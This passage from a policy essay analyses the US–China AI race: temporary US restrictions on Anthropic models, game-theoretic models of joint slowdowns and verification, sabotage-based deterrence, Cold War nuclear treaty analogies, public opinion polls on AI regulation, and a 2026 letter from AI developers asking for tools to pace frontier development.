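Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked with the government and trained an improved classifier, a filter that blocks the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had approved Fable 5 to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", so he justified ending the restriction partly by appealing to the AI race.

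The restriction lasted only eighteen days, but it was meant to solve a specific problem, and Anthropic kept the new filter when the order ended. A temporary order can therefore leave a lasting improvement. This one did not leave a general rule for what the next developer should fix before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that during the same weeks the government made a separate request to OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

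### Rivals and a country's own developers

American restrictions on China have lasted longer than those on American developers. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips has lasted four years in some form. Nobody ever enforced the Diffusion Rule's control of model weights, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement for frontier developers on the first day of his second term.

The race argument explains much of this difference, because it supports restrictions on a rival and counts against restrictions at home, even if officials defend both on security grounds. The costs also fall on different people. A limit on Chinese buyers hurts foreign companies that have little influence in Washington, although Huang's success with the H200 shows that one large American seller can get such a limit eased.

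Controls on rivals have two weaknesses that domestic rules do not. The rival has a strong incentive to evade them, as Chinese companies did by renting chips in Southeast Asia. Governments can also trade the controls away in negotiations. Xi can ask Trump to relax chip controls in return for minerals, but he gains nothing from asking Trump to stop testing American models. A domestic safety rule is therefore fairly safe from trade bargaining, though it is still exposed to lobbying and elections.

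China's record is harder to compare because Announcement 48 is so new. China's limits on what its chatbots may say about politics have lasted, but those protect the Party. If the ministries adopt the proposed ban on exporting AI with strong hacking capabilities and apply it to a popular Chinese model, that would be the first good evidence that China can sustain a security limit on its own developers that also protects other people.

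Both governments have been using export law to deal with dangers that also exist at home. China's proposed ban would still let Chinese customers use the forbidden models. The American order against Fable 5 formally applied only to foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same technique. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Such a law would cover users of every nationality, and officials would have to defend it without arguing that the danger comes from abroad.

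## When can rivals sustain a slowdown?

Governments find it easier to restrict a rival than their own developers, because holding back at home might let the rival overtake them. A joint slowdown would address that worry if each country could trust the other to keep to it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when such a slowdown is realistic. That depends largely on what each government thinks it would gain by winning or lose by falling behind, and national-security framing can change both beliefs.

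### Two countries, one choice

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow frontier AI development or to race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

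Let p be the probability that American officials assign to China slowing. Slowing gives the United States 3p on average, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing if p is at least 1/2, and the calculation is the same for China. Both governments slow if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to race, both race, even though they would both have preferred that both slow.

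Changing one payoff at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the original game | Average payoff from slowing | Average payoff from racing | Slowing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3p | 1 + p | p is at least 1/2 |
| Slowing alone yields −4 instead of 0 | 7p − 4 | 1 + p | p is at least 5/6 |
| Racing alone yields 4 instead of 2 | 3p | 1 + 3p | Never |
| Both racing yields −3 instead of 1 | 3p | 5p − 3 | Always |

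A payoff of −4 for slowing alone represents the fear behind the race argument, that a country which falls behind will be at its rival's mercy. A country with this fear would still like a joint slowdown best, but it would slow only if it were very sure its rival would too. A payoff of 4 for racing alone represents the hope of lasting dominance. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so a promise to slow can't be relied on unless something else changes the payoffs. A payoff of −3 when both race represents macrosecuritization, in which both governments see the race as a threat to humanity.

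That last result relies on the questionable assumption that AI is dangerous only if both countries race. If one country racing alone could lose control of a system that harms everyone, the payoffs should include that danger whenever either country races. Subtracting 4 from each payoff in those outcomes gives a threshold of 1/6. Slowing then makes sense even for a government that thinks its rival will probably race, as long as it sees more than a 1/6 chance that the rival will slow too.

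*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found something similar in a more realistic game, where two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and if the leading company gets too far ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high risk, always racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, much of the dispute about a slowdown comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

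### The security dilemma

The original game ranks the outcomes in the same order as the Stag Hunt, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) took from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. If a player gets 4 for racing alone, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates.

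States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid coasts and seize colonies. Similarly, officials in Washington can sincerely regard American chip controls as defensive, while officials in Beijing see them as a reason to build an AI industry that foreign governments can't cut off from supplies.

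Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the 0 or −4 in the game, was the main driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans argued about this before they built the hydrogen bomb, then called "the super". Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead overall to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead on the hydrogen bomb. Supporters replied that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

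He also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which people who make the race argument often leave out too.

### Why a race makes developers less careful

Even a country that expects to race has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

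Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. The researchers' formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

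| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, enmity = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk falls when μ is higher, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps less. It also falls when e, the hostility between the teams, is lower. Officials raise e when they describe a rival as an enemy whose victory would be unbearable.

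Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its strength has an even chance of winning without taking extra risks. A team that learns it is weak has to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. When all teams know each other's strength, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes an 80% risk of disaster. By this reasoning, reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up can be expected to make American developers less careful. But when enmity and μ are both low, two teams that know each other's strength are safer than two that each know only their own.

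In the model, teams choose once, can't react to each other, and have no agreement to keep, so it is more useful for explaining why racing is dangerous than for explaining whether rivals could stop.

### Checking that the other side has slowed

Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping its promise, which is different from knowing how strong it is. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because information is more useful when the people who receive it can still act on it.

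Verification can sustain a slowdown even in the game where racing alone yields 4. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, after which both countries race and each gets 1. Cheating then yields 4 − 3q on average, while keeping the agreement yields 3. Cheating has no advantage once q reaches 1/3, so inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds time and money to this kind of game. In its example, one country is six months ahead when both agree to pause. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to close that gap, because it had been getting 81% of its progress from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. With the example's payoffs, a 32% chance of detection within those 12 months is enough to deter cheating.

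A pause becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep installing chips. After one year, a country that cheated could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which raises the cost of monitoring until it exceeds the value of the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Shared commitments to safety research extend the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months.

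Gan's figures are assumptions, not forecasts. Even when the threat of detection is just strong enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it, which would reassure few defence ministers. Being overtaken is also less decisive in his scenario than it sounds, because the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule. The follower gains only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. But Gan is right on his main point, that an agreement both sides can check at the start may become impossible to check later, even if neither has cheated.

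Most verification proposals start with computing hardware, because large data centres are hard to hide. Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the two countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests first exchanging information about the locations of major data centres and the capabilities of unreleased models.

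Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also expect the countries to track computing power. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the scientists agree on measuring methods before their governments depended on the results.

Inspection has drawbacks that Gan leaves out of his game. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how to copy or attack it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that governments could misuse verification tools and that cheats could learn from published research on them. Hardware checks may also stop working because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, better algorithms could eventually let people build very powerful AI on ordinary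 computers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that sabotage might remove the incentive to cheat if inspections can't. Schmidt and Wang had both helped promote the idea of an AI race, while Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction risk from AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. The paper argues that if a state saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence, it would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because both sides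 would expect this, neither would make the bid. In the game, the threat lowers the payoff from racing alone to below 3.

This approach doesn't require trust, a treaty or foreign inspectors. But a state must first notice a rival's bid for superintelligence, and a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot. The attack must also work, but cyberattacks might only delay a project, and developers can copy their work to other sites.

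The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think either might take that risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest, and becomes more believable as the two countries get closer to war.

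Supporters can reply that deterrence needs only a reasonable chance of success, and that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. It is a weaker reason to rely on sabotage instead of inspection, because a mistaken attack could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

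### Keeping a lead and the case against racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose it. The race might also lead to war. Governments could hand more nuclear decisions to machines, and because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might believe they would win. People might also lose control of the AI.

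*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that faster development makes loss of control more likely. Researchers increasingly use AI to study AI safety. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less about safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperation on safety research even if governments can't agree to limit capabilities. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But a technique for making AI obey its developers may also make it more useful to an army.

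The strongest argument for keeping a lead comes from the same models that show the dangers of racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide lead allows the winner to be careful, and Jervis thought that states with a margin of safety could risk trusting others. In Gan's scenario, if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American chip controls might therefore make an agreement easier to enforce.

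A leader could even slow down alone for a while. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a joint pause reduces it to 27%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If the follower's own project remains dangerous after that, even a two-year joint pause leaves the probability at 79%.

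The case for a lead has two weaknesses. It works only if the leader uses some of its lead to be more cautious, and chip controls have not yet led to that caution. A lead can also alarm Beijing, since, as Jervis warned, a state that makes itself invulnerable gives others reason to fear it. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to compete while assuring China's leaders that it does not intend to use AI to undermine them. They also doubt that the United States could keep advanced AI to itself, because China has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power. A moderate lead that supports an agreement is easier to justify than an attempt at permanent dominance, which would turn the game into one where neither side ever gains by slowing down.

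### Three nuclear agreements

Enemies sometimes showed restraint during the Cold War. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain agreed to pause when talks on a test ban began that October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in November, and then none of the three tested for almost three years, even without a treaty. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and some of President Eisenhower's advisers thought a ban would preserve an American lead in warhead design.

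Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The moratorium ended during a crisis over Berlin. On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It soon set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but wasn't ready for a new series in the atmosphere until the following April. Monitors easily detected the Soviet tests, but they hadn't given Washington enough warning of the preparations. Gan's clock describes a similar problem, in which a country obeys a pause while becoming better able to break it.

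In August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, who also hoped to reduce fallout and make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The governments couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban would require, so they left out underground tests, which meant each side could check compliance with its own instruments. America's military chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the country kept testing underground and stayed ready to resume other tests.

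The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted more than sixty years. It demands little of its members and is easy to verify, but it did little to slow the arms race, since the superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before. France and China didn't join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each superpower feared that it would need many more missiles if its rival could shoot them down, and that a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, and the two sides later reduced this to one. Both checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 the United States spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The treaty survived,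 partly because one radar didn't give Moscow a working national defence. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. Russia protested but could not stop him. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. Both superpowers had joined the treaty for security reasons, and the United States also left for security reasons, after the enemy had changed.

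How long these agreements lasted depended more on their form than on detection. Monitors quickly saw the Soviet tests that ended the moratorium, and Bush openly announced his withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The moratorium was an informal promise that either side could drop within days, while the ABM Treaty had a notice period and a commission where the two sides could discuss suspected violations. The test-ban treaty lasted longest, probably because it restricted the two sides least.

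### Why a shared danger is not enough

These agreements also help test Nathan Sears's conclusion that great-power rivalry is the main reason states fail to treat dangers to humanity as common threats. In his account, leaders who distrust each other see a new danger mainly as something that could make their country stronger or weaker.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons fits his account. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own and run dangerous nuclear activities, but planned to give up its own bombs only after controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments understood that nuclear war would be terrible, but neither would accept being the weaker party in the meantime, which is the position of a player who slows down alone in the game.

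The treaties of 1963 and 1972 suggest that rivals can still reach agreements. Each superpower put its own interests first and found a limit that served its security and that it could check without trusting the other. Sears explains well why great powers reject sweeping plans to protect everyone, but his account leaves room for narrower bargains. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was more ambitious, but those chemicals had little military importance.

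### Where AI differs

AI is harder to monitor than atmospheric nuclear tests, which spread radioactive debris across borders. A new algorithm can stay on one company's computers. Data centres are large enough to appear in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. AI might help inspectors sort through records and spot cheating, though both governments would first have to trust the AI.

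Rivals also have less time to resolve a dispute about cheating on an AI slowdown. A national missile defence takes years to build, so the United States could argue with Moscow about the Krasnoyarsk radar for most of a decade, whereas the cheater Gan describes needs less than a year. However, a pause by the leader in AI also slows a follower that relies on copying it, which gives the leader a security reason to consider restraint.

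Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, and no company lost customers when testing stopped. Companies own most frontier AI, so each government would have to restrain several competitors at home before it could make commitments abroad. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that one company's restraint slows progress much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partially. In his example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

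Countries outside the agreement could also matter more than they did for nuclear testing. French and Chinese nuclear tests didn't threaten the superpowers' position, but a third country or a company that built superintelligence might.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is the risk of losing control. A nuclear weapon has no aims of its own, so Cold War leaders could hope to survive by deterring each other. A country that wins a race to superintelligence might be destroyed by the system it built. This risk ought to make restraint more attractive than it was in 1958, but only to leaders who believe the risk is real. Nuclear tests left fallout in milk and children's teeth, and everyone could see a mushroom cloud. Governments would have to agree to slow AI before a comparable disaster had shown them the danger.

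## Does the race argument persuade the public?

Politicians who make the race argument often speak as if voters agree with them. An ordinary survey can show whether voters do, but not which argument persuaded them. Researchers can test an argument's effect with a survey experiment, in which they give different messages to randomly chosen groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

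### An experiment from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment with 2,000 American adults in 2018. As they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. The others also read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China (with a quotation from a National Security Council official).
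- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war (with a quotation from Elon Musk).
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and people should use AI for the good of all (with a quotation from Stephen Hawking).

Participants then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other called for cooperation with China, possibly including common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

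Zhang and Dafoe found that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other messages had little effect on support for either military investment or cooperation. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

The official's message was essentially the race argument, and it did not noticeably increase support for military AI. But every group had already read that a race was under way, which may have persuaded some people before they read the articles. The result for Musk's warning is also fragile, because Hawking's article gave the same warning about war and changed little. If the messages had no effect and the six comparisons (three messages for each of two statements) were independent, there would still be about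 a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. Hawking's appeal to humanity resembles macrosecuritization, and these results don't suggest that it persuades people better than an appeal to the nation.

Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending, not rules for developers, and did so years before ChatGPT. No newer experiment seems to have settled whether talk of China turns people against AI safety rules. A simple experiment could test this by asking half the participants whether developers should have to test their models, and asking the other half the same question after telling them that this requirement might help China.

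### How much do Americans want to lead?

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI development (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Of these, 43% answered "extremely" or "very" important, 34% "somewhat" and 22% "not too" or "not at all". Among people aged 65 or older, 56% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

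The think tank RAND drew a more enthusiastic conclusion from its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), and 37% gave it a 10. RAND interpreted this as strong public agreement with the White House that the United States must win the AI race.

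If "somewhat important" counts as support, Pew's figure is 77%, slightly above RAND's. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but only a minority feel strongly about it. Neither survey measured what people would give up for a lead.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership in it was more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. Its researchers infer that many people want the United States to lead because AI offers opportunities, while worry about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry. This worry doesn't always affect behaviour, since DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American app stores in January 2025.

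Many Americans also don't believe their country is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a global poll in which people in much of the world increasingly see China as the leading AI power. The race argument's warning about losing the lead makes little sense to someone who thinks China already has it.

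### When voters have to choose

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead over China. Most chose stricter rules, even if that might mean giving up the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats or independents did, but more of them favoured it than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, most voters had also wanted to keep the lead and slow China's AI development.

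The result was closer when RMG Research put a similar choice to 1,000 registered voters in March 2026. According to Napolitan News Service (2026), which paid for the poll, the question asked whether the bigger risk was leaving AI companies with "limited government regulation" or adopting "strict government regulations" that could let China or a similar country take the lead. Of those voters, 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% weren't sure.

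*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll that asked, without mentioning China, whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Protecting the public led by 80% to 19%. The mention of China may not explain the whole difference from RMG Research's result, because RMG also described the rules as "strict", asked about risks instead of priorities, and let people answer "not sure". Among RMG's respondents who picked a side, 57% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. The China argument may well persuade some voters, but it hasn't produced a majority against regulation in these polls.

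Poll sponsors can influence results through how they word questions. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, ran a poll in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over getting extremely powerful AI first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so both options appealed to national security. The campaign group Public Citizen still cited the poll nearly two years later in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

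The Human Artistry Campaign sponsored a March 2026 poll (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). It had a more direct interest because it is a coalition that includes musicians and actors whose jobs AI threatens. The poll's result agrees with the Fox News and Change Research polls, but it would deserve little weight without them.

### Where the parties differ

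In September 2026, the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 adults. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table compares the parties on this and three other questions.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
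| AI is developing too quickly (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (June 2026) | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| Regulation should put protecting the public before innovation (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| The United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (May 2026) | About 60% | About 40% | Balara |

The parties agree most on protecting the public at home. Even among 2024 Trump voters, only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Republicans are much less willing to coordinate with other countries, so a domestic testing rule would probably be easier to defend to them than an agreement with China.

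### Why people want both

In a September 2026 poll by CBS News and YouGov, people wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to allow some delay. Many people may not have considered the two questions together.

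People can also value a lead without thinking it justifies every sacrifice. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

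Another reason is distrust of companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. People who want America to lead but don't trust its companies have a reason to want those companies regulated. Voters may also doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead, and they would probably be right about many rules, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan.

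### Safety against innovation in seven countries

In December 2025 Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested such trade-offs on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary proposals with randomly assigned features. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe three features:

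- The regulation aims to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology companies develop it.
- It applies at either the national or the international level.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The main measure was the marginal mean, the average chance that people choose a proposal with a given feature, whatever its other features:

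MM(safety) = E[Y | objective = safety]

Participants chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

Americans, Britons and Germans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Across the seven countries, the preference was about as strong for warfare as for the workplace, even though people had just read that AI could bring a battlefield advantage. That counts against the idea that people abandon safety once military strength is involved. But no proposal stated that a safety rule would let a rival overtake the country, so Lundgren and Tallberg tested the appeal of innovation more than the race argument.

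In an exploratory analysis, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Officials and legislators tend to come from the first group, so they might find arguments for speed more convincing than most voters do. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey politicians.

### What do people in China think?

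Chinese participants in the same study supported AI regulation more strongly than those in any other country, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States. They also leaned weakly towards safety over innovation, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072) except when the researchers left out the weights that adjust the sample to match the population.

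Chinese participants preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference, which is discouraging for a joint slowdown. People in the other five countries favoured international regulation.

Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, an older survey of students at elite Chinese universities, reports that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm and 85.3% thought the government should regulate it. The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, yet 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. These students may one day advise the government, but their views are a poor guide to what most Chinese people think.

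Surveys in China have a deeper problem, because people may hesitate to criticise official policy in a questionnaire and have few chances to hear others criticise it. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the country's quiet public debate to "control, not consent". State media can also move opinion towards whatever position the government adopts. Since China's AI rules deal largely with online content, some respondents who support regulation may be thinking of scams and rumours rather than systems that escape human control.

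### Does public opinion protect a safety measure?

Public support could help a measure survive a change of government, but only if politicians expect to lose votes by dropping it. In the May Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The poll doesn't show how they would rank AI against prices or health care, because people can call many issues urgent when asked about each one separately. Good evidence on that ranking is lacking.

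Voters also don't clearly favour either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When Fox News (2026) made voters choose in April, they picked the Democrats by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. A politician who weakens a safety rule therefore has little reason to fear losing voters to the other party over it.

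There are some signs of public pressure on politicians to regulate AI. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) compared survey answers with voting records and found that voters favoured regulation more than non-voters did, so politicians can't dismiss this support as coming from people who don't vote. A poll of voters in contested areas found overwhelming support for a federal AI agency and a government safety test. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted that this would put more pressure on lawmakers. State legislators in California and New York passed safety laws, and the Senate refused to override the states.

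Federal policy has followed opinion much less closely. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but accepts that public concern may change the debate without changing policy. The race argument may work better on officials than on voters. Samm Sacks's remark about attaching the word "China" to a proposal was about Washington.

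Opinion about AI can also change quickly. In RMG Research's polls, 48% of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America in July 2025 and 28% thought they were bad. By March 2026, each view had 39% support. Lundgren and Tallberg expect attitudes to keep changing with events, as attitudes towards nuclear power did after accidents. An AI accident would probably strengthen support for AI rules, while a Chinese breakthrough could weaken it.

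The one rough test of how a rival's progress affects public opinion is a Change Research survey from March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington. Support for stricter rules at home may have been higher before R1 came out, but most voters still preferred them, even if they made American companies less competitive.

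## What happened when AI developers called for a slowdown in 2026?

American AI executives had warned Washington for years that restrictions would help China. On 28 July 2026, many of them asked the government to help build a way to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, had signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

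The signers' one request was that Washington support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. By the next day 1,224 people had signed, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, who welcomed the letter and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

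The signatories asked for tools to verify and enforce a slowdown, not for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning that no single company or country can bring about a slowdown alone. The request named no rival, but it was designed with the objection in mind that slowing down would let China get ahead. According to Fortune (2026), the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, so no American company would have to slow down before its Chinese competitors did. The letter was also easy to sign because nobody had to give up anything until the tools existed.

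The Institute for Progress, a think tank, turned the request into a policy programme. Among other things, it wants the American government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare ways of checking compliance before they are needed.

### The accidents behind the calls

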